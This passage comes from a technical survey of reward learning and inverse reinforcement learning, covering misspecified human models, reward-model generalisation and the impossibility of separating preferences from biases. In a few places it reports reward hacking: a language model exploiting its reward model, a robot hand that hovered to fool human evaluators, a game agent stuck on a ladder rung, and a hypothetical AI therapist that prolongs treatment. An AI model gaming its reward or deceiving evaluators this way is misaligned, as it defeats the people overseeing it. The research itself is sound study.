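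An average error below 0.064 minutes would have prevented this. For the track to look as good as the motorway, the network's estimate for the track has to be wrong by at least 64 minutes, which adds 0.064 minutes to the average. If only one trip in a million had used the track, the same mistake would have added 0.000064 minutes, and if nobody had ever used it, it would have added nothing. So no single level of error is low enough for all datasets. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not ensure low regret, the usual word in this literature for suboptimality.

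Measuring the distance between two rewards directly has the same difficulty, because it also requires a set of states on which to compare them. Tien and colleagues found that, on the training data, rewards learned from noisy judges were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect judges, but the order was reversed on the states that the trained policies visited. A useful test therefore has to include training a policy on the reward and judging the results in the states it reaches. In a simulation, the results are easy to judge because the true reward is available. For a person's preferences, somebody would have to judge the new behaviour, and in a new setting that means collecting new evidence about what the person wants.

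Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this by penalising the agent for straying from the data, but performance became worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well. They still expect that some form of the idea could work.

### Learning one reward from several versions of a task

Training the network on the same task under different conditions should make it easier to discard features that matter in only one version. Gui and Doshi build on this idea. In one example, their method learns from the behaviour of two simulated ants, each with a different pair of legs disabled. A network compresses every state into a short description, and a separate network for each ant is trained to reconstruct the full state from it. Because both ants share the compressing network, the description tends to keep what they have in common, such as how the torso moves. The method learns a reward that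 depends only on this description, then uses that reward to train a third ant with another pair of legs disabled.

Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, retested this method on four simulated bodies. When only the dynamics changed, it reached 96% to 98% of the expert's score. On new combinations of dynamics and goals that the learner had seen only separately, it reached only 50% to 57%. Their new method, also called ConTraIRL, learns separate descriptions of the dynamics and the goal, and combines them in the new setting. It reached 93% to 97%.

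These figures depend on giving each learner 20% of the states from an expert's run in the new setting. For ConTraIRL, the environment also supplied labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task. The table shows scores on HalfCheetah, as a fraction of the expert's score, with fewer of the expert's states.

| Share of expert states from the new setting | 20% | 10% | 5% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
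| ConTraIRL | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Gui and Doshi's earlier method | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Direct matching of the expert, no explicit reward | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Every method failed when it had no expert states from the new setting, although the learner had already seen the goal and the dynamics. Gui and colleagues place that case outside the scope of their work, but it matters most for value learning. The method that matches the expert's states directly, without an explicit reward, came close to ConTraIRL at 20%, so much of the success at that level probably comes from seeing some of the expert's states.

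ConTraIRL's reward measures how closely the agent's states resemble the expert's, so it is a rather indirect account of what the expert wants. But in a harder test, where a simulated robot had to feed, give a drink to or scratch a person among obstacles arranged in new ways, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for direct matching and 4% for the earlier method.

### Using language to match new objects to old ones

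Changed dynamics are one kind of novelty. A robot that tidies desks will also meet objects that it has never seen, and a network trained on paintbrushes may give modelling clay any score at all. Amin, Dennler and Bobu, in *GIFT*, avoid asking the reward network about unfamiliar objects. Their method has four steps:

1. The robot learns a reward from demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL. The demonstrator might pack a paintbrush, for instance.
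2. A language model reads descriptions of the demonstrations alongside descriptions of ordinary movements in the same scenes, and summarises what the person seems to want, such as "pack art supplies".
3. In a new scene, the language model decides which objects matter to that aim. It matches each of them to an object from training that played the same role and marks the rest as distractors.
4. The robot scores its plans with the old reward, as though the clay were the paintbrush.

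The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects, and on a real robot arm. In comparisons between pairs of trajectories, GIFT did better than methods that match objects by appearance or by the similarity of their names. For example, matching by appearance pairs a paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and matching by name pairs it with a toothbrush.

All the transfer comes from the language model's general knowledge of what people usually mean, and the reward generalises no better than before. A person who packs a paintbrush and a sketchbook may be packing art supplies or flat objects, and if the demonstrations leave this open, the language model selects the more common reading. This knowledge is strong evidence for everyday tasks but helps less when a person's aims are unusual. It is the kind of evidence Skalse and Abate had in mind when they suggested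 restricting the learner to likely rewards.

The matching is also all or nothing. If the demonstrator kept a coffee cup away from a laptop, a new object that water could damage gets exactly the same reward as the laptop, whether it is a hospital monitor or a cheap calculator. The framework allows for degrees of similarity, but the experiments did not use them.

### Reward models for language models

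The most widely used learned rewards are the reward models for training language models. People or AI systems compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A language model's answers change as it trains, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike the text it learned from. McKinney and colleagues cite two early results on this. In one, a language model learned to exploit its reward model when training went on too long. In the other, which Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, a reward model became worse at predicting human choices as the scores of the two answers rose. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the reward model was least reliable on the answers the language model was learning to produce.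 The frozen classifier that Wiliński and colleagues used in 2026 failed in the same way, and ended up scoring long answers above the real examples.

Developers can limit the damage by collecting new comparisons of the latest answers and updating the reward model. This keeps the training data close to current behaviour but requires asking people repeatedly. It is a good way to train a model under supervision, though it reveals little about how a reward would perform in a setting where nobody can be asked.

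The demonstrations used in IRL show mostly good behaviour, whereas a judge making comparisons can choose between two bad runs, which gives the learner information about regions that a competent demonstrator avoids. The judge also rates the clips directly, and the Bradley–Terry formula contains no transition law or plan, so the learner does not have to work out how far a choice reflects the person's wishes and how far it reflects the roads. In the experiments by McKinney, Tien and their colleagues, the rewards failed because the data covered too little or the network generalised badly, and better coverage could in principle have fixed much of this. Rewards inferred from demonstrations face the same two problems, as well as the ambiguity between reward and shaping. However, a judge gives an opinion about behaviour on a screen, whereas the commuter's drive to work takes up her own time every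 morning, and she may reveal preferences there that she would not think to mention if asked.

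## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

In most of the experiments so far, the demonstrator or judge was a program that followed the assumed behavioural model exactly. People, however, forget things, act on false beliefs and put off work they care about. An IRL algorithm that assumes otherwise has the wrong model of the person, which researchers call misspecification. It may still predict the person's actions well, because it adjusts the inferred reward until the predictions fit. This makes the inferred reward wrong, and the algorithm can't check it because the data contain only actions, not the true reward.

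### Good predictions from the wrong reward

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who goes to a cafe that has already closed. If an algorithm inferring her preferences assumes that she knew the opening hours, it can't conclude that she went for a drink, so it has to attribute the trip to something else, such as a liking for walks. This fits the trip as well as the true explanation, that she wanted a drink and didn't know the cafe was closed. But if the cafe starts to deliver, a planner using the inferred reward will send her out for a walk and order nothing.

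Mistakes about what a person can do have a similar effect. If the map shows a tunnel too low for the commuter's van, an algorithm that doesn't account for the van's height will infer that she strongly dislikes the tunnel. Forgetting is even harder to model. Someone who keeps resetting forgotten passwords may appear to want to reset them.

Steinhardt and Evans also ran IRL on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She gets a reward of −1 for working and a reward of R for finishing, and the algorithm has to infer R. Finishing early is very slightly better than finishing late, so a perfectly rational person would work on the first day if R was above 1 and never if it was below, but Alice works on the ninth day.

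One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses much of its value over the first days of delay and less over later ones. Suppose that anything d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value, that the reward arrives the day after the work, and that R is 2.5. Each morning Alice compares two plans:

Work today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25

Work tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33

Tomorrow looks better every day until the last, when the only alternative to working is to get nothing.

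Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. One assumed she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random error, and the other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After Alice had put off the task for six days, the first model gave a very high probability that R was below 1, meaning that she did not care enough about the task to do it. An assistant acting on that estimate might have cleared the task from her diary. When she finished on the ninth day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now treated all nine days as random error. The model with discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

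Longer plans make this worse. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal and gets two days wrong, it scores only 98%, so the first model fits better. If a short cut to the goal then appears, the first model predicts that she will carry on with the boring task, and a planner that optimises that model's reward would find her more boring tasks.

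The details of her behaviour might still reveal the goal, since someone preparing for an exam studies differently from someone who studies for fun. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but cite language modelling as a warning. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that ignored this structure predicted the next word better than models that built it in. They suggest giving more weight to predictions closely tied to the reward, so that predicting what she does when a short cut opens counts for more than predicting another boring day.

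Such moments may be missing from the data. Internet services mostly record short snapshots of many different people. Even a service that follows one student for years might log that she read course notes every evening but miss the exam and the internship it led to.

### How much error each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard behavioural models are robust to. In their setup, the demonstrator follows one model, while a learner with unlimited data assumes another. The assumed model is robust to the error if every reward that fits the data has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Under a stricter standard, every such reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Both standards apply only to the environment where the demonstrator acted.

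| Model the learner assumes | Finds the right optimal policies | Ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Not even then |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the best action is always the likeliest | Only if the sole error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | Only if the sole error is in α |

The optimality model is fragile because it treats every action the demonstrator chooses as optimal, so even a single mistake counts as ideal behaviour. This is why the commuter's 27 mornings on the motorway forced the inferred value of the quiet to be exactly four minutes.

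The Boltzmann model works despite any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person is still more likely to take the best action in each state than any worse one. Random slips usually meet this condition, but procrastination doesn't. Working is Alice's best action on each of the first eight days, but she doesn't work on any of them.

Identifying the best action may also not be enough for transfer. Suppose the commuter prefers road A to B, and B to C, but out of habit takes A on 60 mornings in 100, B on 10 and C on 30. A learner with the Boltzmann model correctly concludes that A is best but ranks C above B. This does no harm while A is open, but if A closes, the learner will choose C over B.

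Even the two noisy models can't safely replace each other. Suppose one road leads to a single route, while another leads to a fork with two routes that are each half a minute slower. A driver who follows maximum causal entropy with α = 1 values having a choice, so she takes the road to the fork about 55% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the slower road is better.

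A wrong β is harmless on the roads where the learner watched the commuter, but it can spoil transfer. Depending on β, the learner estimated that quiet was worth eight minutes or five to her, and either was enough to justify the slower back road. If jams fall from 20% of mornings to 13%, however, the motorway becomes six minutes faster, so the learner would choose it under the five-minute estimate but not the eight-minute one. Because the learner had fixed the penalty for each minute of travel in advance, the error in β affected only its estimate of the value of quiet. If it had inferred that penalty as well, the error would have changed only the scale of the reward.

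Errors about the discount factor or the transition law break nearly every model. The proof again relies on potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

For example, suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses a treat worth 8 now over one worth 10 three steps later, because the later treat is worth only 7.3 to her now. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that the later treat is worth less than about 8.2. If she could have either that treat or one worth 9 immediately, the learner would wrongly give her the one worth 9. Such mistakes are likely because, as Skalse and Abate note, researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

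### When the model is only slightly wrong

Under these theorems, a reward with any error, however small, counts as wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error on the scale described earlier, where 0 means two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. Almost any two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

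They prove that if the learner's discount factor or transition law is wrong at all, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. But the smaller the mistake, the more extreme the rewards must be to do damage. If the discount factor is off by 0.001, shaping has to move a reward of about 1,000 from one step to another to overturn a preference worth 1. As with changed dynamics, limiting the size of rewards therefore helps when the mistake is small.

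Another theorem concerns small errors in the behaviour itself, which might come from a quirk of the person or too little data. It covers every model in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. For these models, no limit on the error in behaviour, however tight, guarantees a distance below 1.

People who barely care about an outcome behave almost alike, whether they slightly like it or slightly dislike it. If β is 1, a driver takes a road 50.25% of the time when it is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time when it is worse by 0.01. The two rewards point in opposite directions, so they are as far apart as two rewards can be, but a tiny error could make us mistake one for the other. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because we can add the same large shaping term to both.

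This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance ignores the scale of each reward. Reversing a preference that hardly matters therefore counts as the worst possible error, even though the driver would lose almost nothing from the reversal in the original setting. The reversal becomes harmful if the preference matters much more in a new setting, as in the two-state example, where a reversed reward fitted both demonstrators almost perfectly.

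### Conditions under which a better model helps

If slightly wrong models could always lead to terrible rewards, there would be little point in improving them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions under which a more accurate model does give a more accurate reward. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, such as feature weights, and measure the error as the squared distance between the true parameters and the inferred ones. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities π* and the assumed ones π̃:

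D(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ π*(a | s) log [ π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s) ]

This is zero when the two agree and grows as the model gives lower probabilities to things the person often does.

The first result is negative. When actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model, we can construct a person who is as close to the model as we like but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are the most likely ones for this person, so the failure doesn't depend on an unlucky sample.

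Hong and colleagues give an example in which someone sets a dial between 0 and 1. She prefers low settings if θ is near 0 and high ones if θ is near 1. The learner sees her choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but people with such a low θ greatly overrate a tiny range of settings around 1. The range can be so narrow that this error hardly affects the divergence, yet it includes the only setting the learner saw. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the error would have to affect exactly the recorded actions and not the ones right beside them.

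Their positive result requires the log-probability of every action to be strongly concave in θ, both for the person and for the assumed model. This means that as we vary θ, the log-probability rises to a single peak and curves away from it at a rate of at least some constant c. Then, on average over datasets:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[ D(π* ‖ π̃) ]

Here θ* is the true parameter and θ̃ the inferred one, and the expectation on the right is over the states the person visits.

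With plenty of data, the assumed model at the true parameters fits the behaviour worse than a perfect model would by exactly the divergence D, so moving to other parameters can improve the fit by at most D. The fit falls by at least (c/2) times the squared distance from its peak, so the peak can't be far from the true parameters. Because this limits the squared error, halving the bound on the reward error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

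The concavity condition fails if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found this in a grid of only nine squares, where moving up was best when θ was between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The condition also seems to fail for the person who worked for 99 days. Enjoying the task and wanting the goal are very different rewards that fit her behaviour almost equally well, so the fit either has two peaks or is nearly flat between the two rewards.

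Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two common biases. With |A| actions and rewards between −R and R, it is at most 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the person's error about the dynamics. For someone who is too short-sighted, it is at most 2|A|R/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ*)] times the difference between the learner's discount factor, γ, and the person's, γ*. These bounds are very loose. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the first bound is 800 times the error. If the person misjudges the chance of a slip by 10 percentage points, the error is 0.2 and the bound is 160. By comparison, a model that gives each of the four actions equal probability has a divergence of at most 1.4 for any person.

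The experiments were more encouraging than these figures. In three small grid worlds, a simulated demonstrator could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. Larger biases led to larger errors in the inferred value of the goal, but small divergences from the assumed model never produced large errors. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the learner had to infer where a pilot was trying to land a spacecraft. This was true both of pilots who misjudged the effect of their engines and of pilots who were still learning.

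They then collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a clone on these flights to represent human behaviour, then gradually mixed it into a model of a near-optimal pilot. The estimate of the landing site steadily improved as the clone's share grew.

In each of these tests, the learner had only one number to infer, and the researchers assumed that the data would identify it. They could also build an accurate model of the pilots because they knew where each pilot was trying to land. For most human behaviour, nobody knows the goal in advance, and a further question is whether a learner can discover people's biases without knowing it.

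Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between rewards, since rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. They also note that real data rarely have a single best-fitting reward. Hong and colleagues accept both limitations. Because some new environments greatly amplify small differences between rewards, they couldn't guarantee good performance everywhere, so they measured error in the parameters instead.

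This amplification has a limit if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose each feature lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9. The discounted total of a feature over a whole plan is then at most 10, so an error of 0.01 in one weight reduces the total discounted reward a planner achieves by at most 0.1 in any environment where the same features apply. Improving the behavioural model is therefore most likely to help transfer when the learner already knows which features matter and has only a few weights to infer.

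### Mistaking a promising position for a good one

Learners that infer rewards from comparisons often confuse what a person wants for its own sake with what she chooses as a means to something else. Suppose an assistant sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may love ice cream and dislike vegetables but eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines what happens when a learner can't tell these cases apart.

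The usual Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people compare two clips by the reward earned within each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. A viewer will probably prefer a clip of a robot walking towards treasure to one of it walking away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither. The paper therefore assumes that people score a clip by

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s at the last step but one) + V(final state)

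where V is the value of a state, meaning the reward they expect from there onwards. Suppose each clip shows a single step and both clips in a pair start from the same state. The reward at the start is then the same, so only the value of the final state can affect the choice. The paper proves that, with enough comparisons to connect all the states, a learner using the standard formula recovers V exactly, apart from a constant, and takes it for the reward. With longer clips it recovers a mixture of the two.

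The paper's example of how a slight mixture goes wrong has three states: a waiting state, a stepping stone and a goal. From the waiting state, an agent that tries to move on has a small chance of reaching the stepping stone at each step. It can stay on the stepping stone as long as it likes or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state. With a 1% chance of moving on and a goal worth 1,000, the figures are:

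| | Waiting state | Stepping stone | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 1,000 |
| Value, compared with the waiting state | 0 | 979 | 990 |
| Mixture of 95% reward and 5% value | 0 | 48 | 1,000 |

An agent that keeps going round earns a true average of 9.8 per step. Under the mixture, going round is worth about 10 per step and staying on the stepping stone is worth 48. An agent that maximises the mixture therefore stays on the stone and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average possible. With these numbers, the same happens whenever value makes up more than about 1.1% of the mixture.

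Something similar happened in 2018, when researchers trained an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from human feedback. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* predicts this problem wherever an agent can rarely return to the real goal but can easily repeat a step towards it. It gives the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist might keep setting one-minute exercises forever. The paper's theorem covers only the three-state example.

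Potential shaping also gives reward for reaching promising states, but it takes the same amount back when the agent leaves or stays, so the extra reward can't accumulate. A learner could similarly interpret human judgements as measuring how much worse an action is than the best one available. This quantity, called the advantage, is the true reward shaped with V as the potential. Bradley Knox and colleagues, whose work the paper reviews, note that using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies, although approximations performed poorly in their experiments. Like other shaped rewards, the exact advantage would transfer badly, because V depends on the old dynamics.

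Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a remedy he developed with Henrik Marklund. The learner assumes that people score clips by reward plus final value, and infers the reward r and the values V separately from their choices. It can then discard V and use r to calculate values for the new setting. Separating the two requires enough varied comparisons, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* warns that perfect separation may be too difficult. Van Roy adds that people may also track things missing from the learner's description of the state, in which case the learner has to infer what they are judging as well as how they judge it.

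### When the evaluator misunderstands what happened

People can also give misleading feedback because they misunderstand what they have seen. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball while people judged it on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, and some evaluators thought it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. Praise for hovering would then be evidence that the evaluator wants the robot to grasp the ball.

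Their model describes behaviour by a set of features. What an event is really worth to the evaluator depends on the features it really has, while her feedback depends on the features she believes it has:

True worth = Σ (actual amount of each feature) × (worth of that feature)

Feedback = Σ (believed amount of each feature) × (worth of that feature)

Suppose the features are grasping the ball and scratching the table. The evaluator scores one video 5 because she believes the hand grasped the ball without scratching the table. She scores another 2 because she believes the hand grasped the ball but scratched the table. If the learner is given these beliefs, it can calculate that a grasp is worth 5 and a scratch −3. If it then detects that the hand in the first video was only hovering, it assigns that behaviour a value of 0, whereas a learner that used the score directly would assign it 5.

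The evaluator doesn't have to be right about any particular video. Even if she was wrong to think the second video showed a scratch, her feedback on it still reveals how much she minds scratches. But if no video makes her think of a scratch, her feedback will be the same however much she minds scratches. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the true worth of everything the robot might do if weighted sums of her beliefs about the videos can reproduce the features of every possible event.

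Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, so they also show that the learner can use a different and larger set, provided that a linear translation turns those features into hers in a way that agrees with her beliefs, and that her feedback still determines what every event is worth. They suggest taking these features from the internal representations of large AI models, but report no experiments. A larger set is more likely to include the person's own features, but it leaves more for her feedback to determine.

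The learner must also know what she believed about each video, which is likely to be hardest when an AI system does something she has never seen. Lang and Forré cite evidence that language models can already mislead people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and code. To interpret her approval of an unfamiliar plan, the learner would first have to predict how she will misunderstand it.

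## Separating what people want from their mistakes

Knowing what mistakes people make would help a learner, but someone has to identify those mistakes first. In 2015 Christiano described a version of this task with every practical obstacle removed, the "easy goal inference problem". We have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we have to say, even roughly, what that person wants. For the commuter, the table would include the road she takes in any weather, what she does when a bridge closes, and what she answers when someone asks her why. Christiano thought the problem was wide open even with these advantages.

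A machine meant to make better choices than a person does must sometimes choose differently than that person would, and it needs a model of the person's errors to know when. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

Rohin Shah, who has tried to learn human biases from data, gave an example in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Someone wears a seat belt but eats a lot of cake. A learner that assumes she never errs can conclude that she minds dying in a crash but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. A machine with that reward would protect her from accidents but ignore her heart health. Filan objected that a person can want a long life and still enjoy some cake. The learner therefore has to determine how much of her cake eating, if any, was a mistake.

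An account that treats the cake as a lapse and one that treats it as worth the risk can both fit the table perfectly. Researchers usually choose between models by checking which one predicts better, but they can't do that here because the table already predicts everything she will do.

Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also warns that a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what we want to know.

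### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem a formal statement. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner covers everything about how the person turns wishes into actions, including skill, forgetfulness and bias. Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β is one example, although the formalism itself uses deterministic policies. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behaviour if together they produce it.

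Take the junction where left leads Home and right leads to the Shop, and suppose the driver always turns left. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Planner | Reward | What the driver does | What a machine maximising the reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best option | Home 1, Shop 0 | Turns left | Takes her Home |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst option | Home −1, Shop 0 | Turns left | Takes her to the Shop |
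| Ignores the reward: always turns left | Home 0, Shop 0 | Turns left | Either |

The third planner would turn left whatever the reward was, so we could replace the zeros in its reward with any other numbers. We can construct a planner like this for any behaviour, so every possible reward is compatible with everything a person does, given a suitable planner. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a "no free lunch" result and compare it to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

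Some rival explanations are much less contrived. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. We find the first explanation obvious because we know people tend to underestimate how long things take.

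### Why more environments do not settle it

Earlier, the driver's choices after the roads had swapped showed whether she wanted to be Home or liked pressing left. That inference assumed that she was Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Under that assumption, if she turned towards Home on 71% of trips in both layouts, her reward for being Home was 1, which counts as 0.9 at the junction because it comes one step later and γ is 0.9. But if β were −1, meaning that she favoured worse options, a reward of −1 for being Home would explain her trips in both layouts equally well.

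A third layout wouldn't help either, because Christiano's table already covers what she would do on every possible map, and both explanations could reproduce all of it. The rank condition for several environments can identify a reward only because it takes the planner as given. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the result that if the planner follows the soft formulas, behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to a potential for each state. Without any assumption about the planner, the same behaviour doesn't narrow down the reward at all.

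An earlier draft by the same two researchers, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), works out the consequences for transfer. A machine watches someone in one environment and then acts for them in another with the same states and actions but possibly different dynamics. Whatever policy the machine follows, its loss under some reward compatible with the person's behaviour is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer.

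Suppose each destination at the junction could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible loss is 2, from going to a place worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A machine risks losing 2 whether it takes the driver Home or to the Shop. If it tosses a coin to decide, it loses at most 1 on average, which is the best it can guarantee.

The proof for larger worlds is similar. It uses the reward with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, together with the negative of that reward. A policy's losses under these two rewards add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them must be at least half of it.

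### Why a simple explanation may be the wrong one

An anti-rational driver who hates being Home sounds like a needlessly complicated theory, so we might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then showed how to turn any compatible pair into a bad one with little extra code:

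1. Run the planner on the reward, which gives the person's policy.
2. Build a new pair from that policy. One option is a planner that always returns the policy, with a reward of zero. Another is a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person would do and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.

If the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and these steps take 100, the new pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. A machine given the first reward would have no reason to do anything in particular, and one given the second would copy the person exactly, including their mistakes. Reversing both the reward and the planner is even easier, because it takes only two minus signs.

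The draft also considers other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores reward, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the standard bad pairs, but combining one bad pair in half the states with another in the rest could get around this requirement.

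This shows that some bad pairs are nearly as short as the shortest one. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but don't prove, that the pair we want is longer. Their main argument is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about human bias. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of this effect in each case, while the bad pairs contain no such information.

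That argument is incomplete, because the bad pairs still have to contain the person's whole policy, including the effect of every bias on every choice. The shortest way to describe the policy might be to describe the person's goals and how she pursues them. The intended pair would then be the shortest, and the bad ones would be slightly longer because they are built from it. In a common formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so 100 extra bits would practically rule them out.

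A similar argument could be made against simplicity in physics, since a single law listing everything that ever happens could replace the laws of nature. Few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason, but they are looking for a theory that predicts events. Value learning has to divide an accurate theory of behaviour into what the person wants and the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, and the shortest description of a brain may not divide that way.

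The conjecture about complexity is therefore open. Either way, the reversed pair is a problem, because it is almost the same length as the intended pair, and which one is shorter may depend on the programming language.

### Adding assumptions

To choose between pairs that predict the same behaviour, the learner needs what Armstrong calls a normative assumption. His post *Normative assumptions* explains that no observation can confirm or refute such an assumption, so it is part of the definition of the person's reward. One example is "People are more likely to do what is better for them", which most inverse reinforcement learning already relies on.

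It is unclear whether a few obvious assumptions would be enough to separate what people want from their mistakes. In the comments on a post by Armstrong, a reader describes picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. The anti-rational explanation implies that he wanted to be stabbed, which we can surely reject. Armstrong agrees that it takes very little information to reject any one explanation. But many others would remain, and he argues that excluding enough of them would amount to writing the person's reward by hand. The reader doubts this and proposes scoring candidate rewards on a large set of clear cases, an idea that neither of them had tested.

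Weaker assumptions about people's mistakes are easier to believe, but they let an observer infer less about what people want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning, and assumes only that her average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can then infer only her preferred action in each state, so if that action is unavailable in a new setting, the observer doesn't know which one she would want instead. Assuming Boltzmann rationality gives the observer guarantees about the whole reward, but the paper points out that people with limited abilities don't satisfy this assumption, because they would need to know exactly how good every action is.

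*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) borrows an assumption from economics, that the demonstrator is rationally inattentive and gathers information only as far as it is worth the effort. It infers both her preferences and how much effort paying attention takes her, and returns a set of possible answers for each. On this view, the commuter who misses a sign about roadworks has made no mistake, because reading every sign would have been more trouble than the occasional delay. That may be true of road signs, but it would be an implausible explanation of why someone misses the symptoms of a serious illness.

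Mistakes can even help a learner infer preferences, but only if it already knows what kind of mistakes they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would stay away from a hole whichever reward she preferred, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes more, so a learner that knows she is optimistic can infer her preference.

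### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward and predicts what the demonstrator will do. The network stands in for the demonstrator's planner, so it can learn her biases. The researchers could then search for the reward that best explained her behaviour, given that planner.

They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in 14-by-14 grid worlds with seven rewarded squares. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some discounted the future hyperbolically, and some were over- or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed. Half of the 12 also chose with Boltzmann noise. To get round the no-free-lunch result, they tried two extra assumptions. In one version, the network trained on 7,000 examples with known true rewards. In the other, it first learned to imitate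 an optimal planner and then adjusted to the demonstrator.

The table shows what share of the best possible true reward a perfect planner earned using the inferred reward, averaged over all 12 demonstrators. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed.

| Method | True reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 61.3% |
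| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
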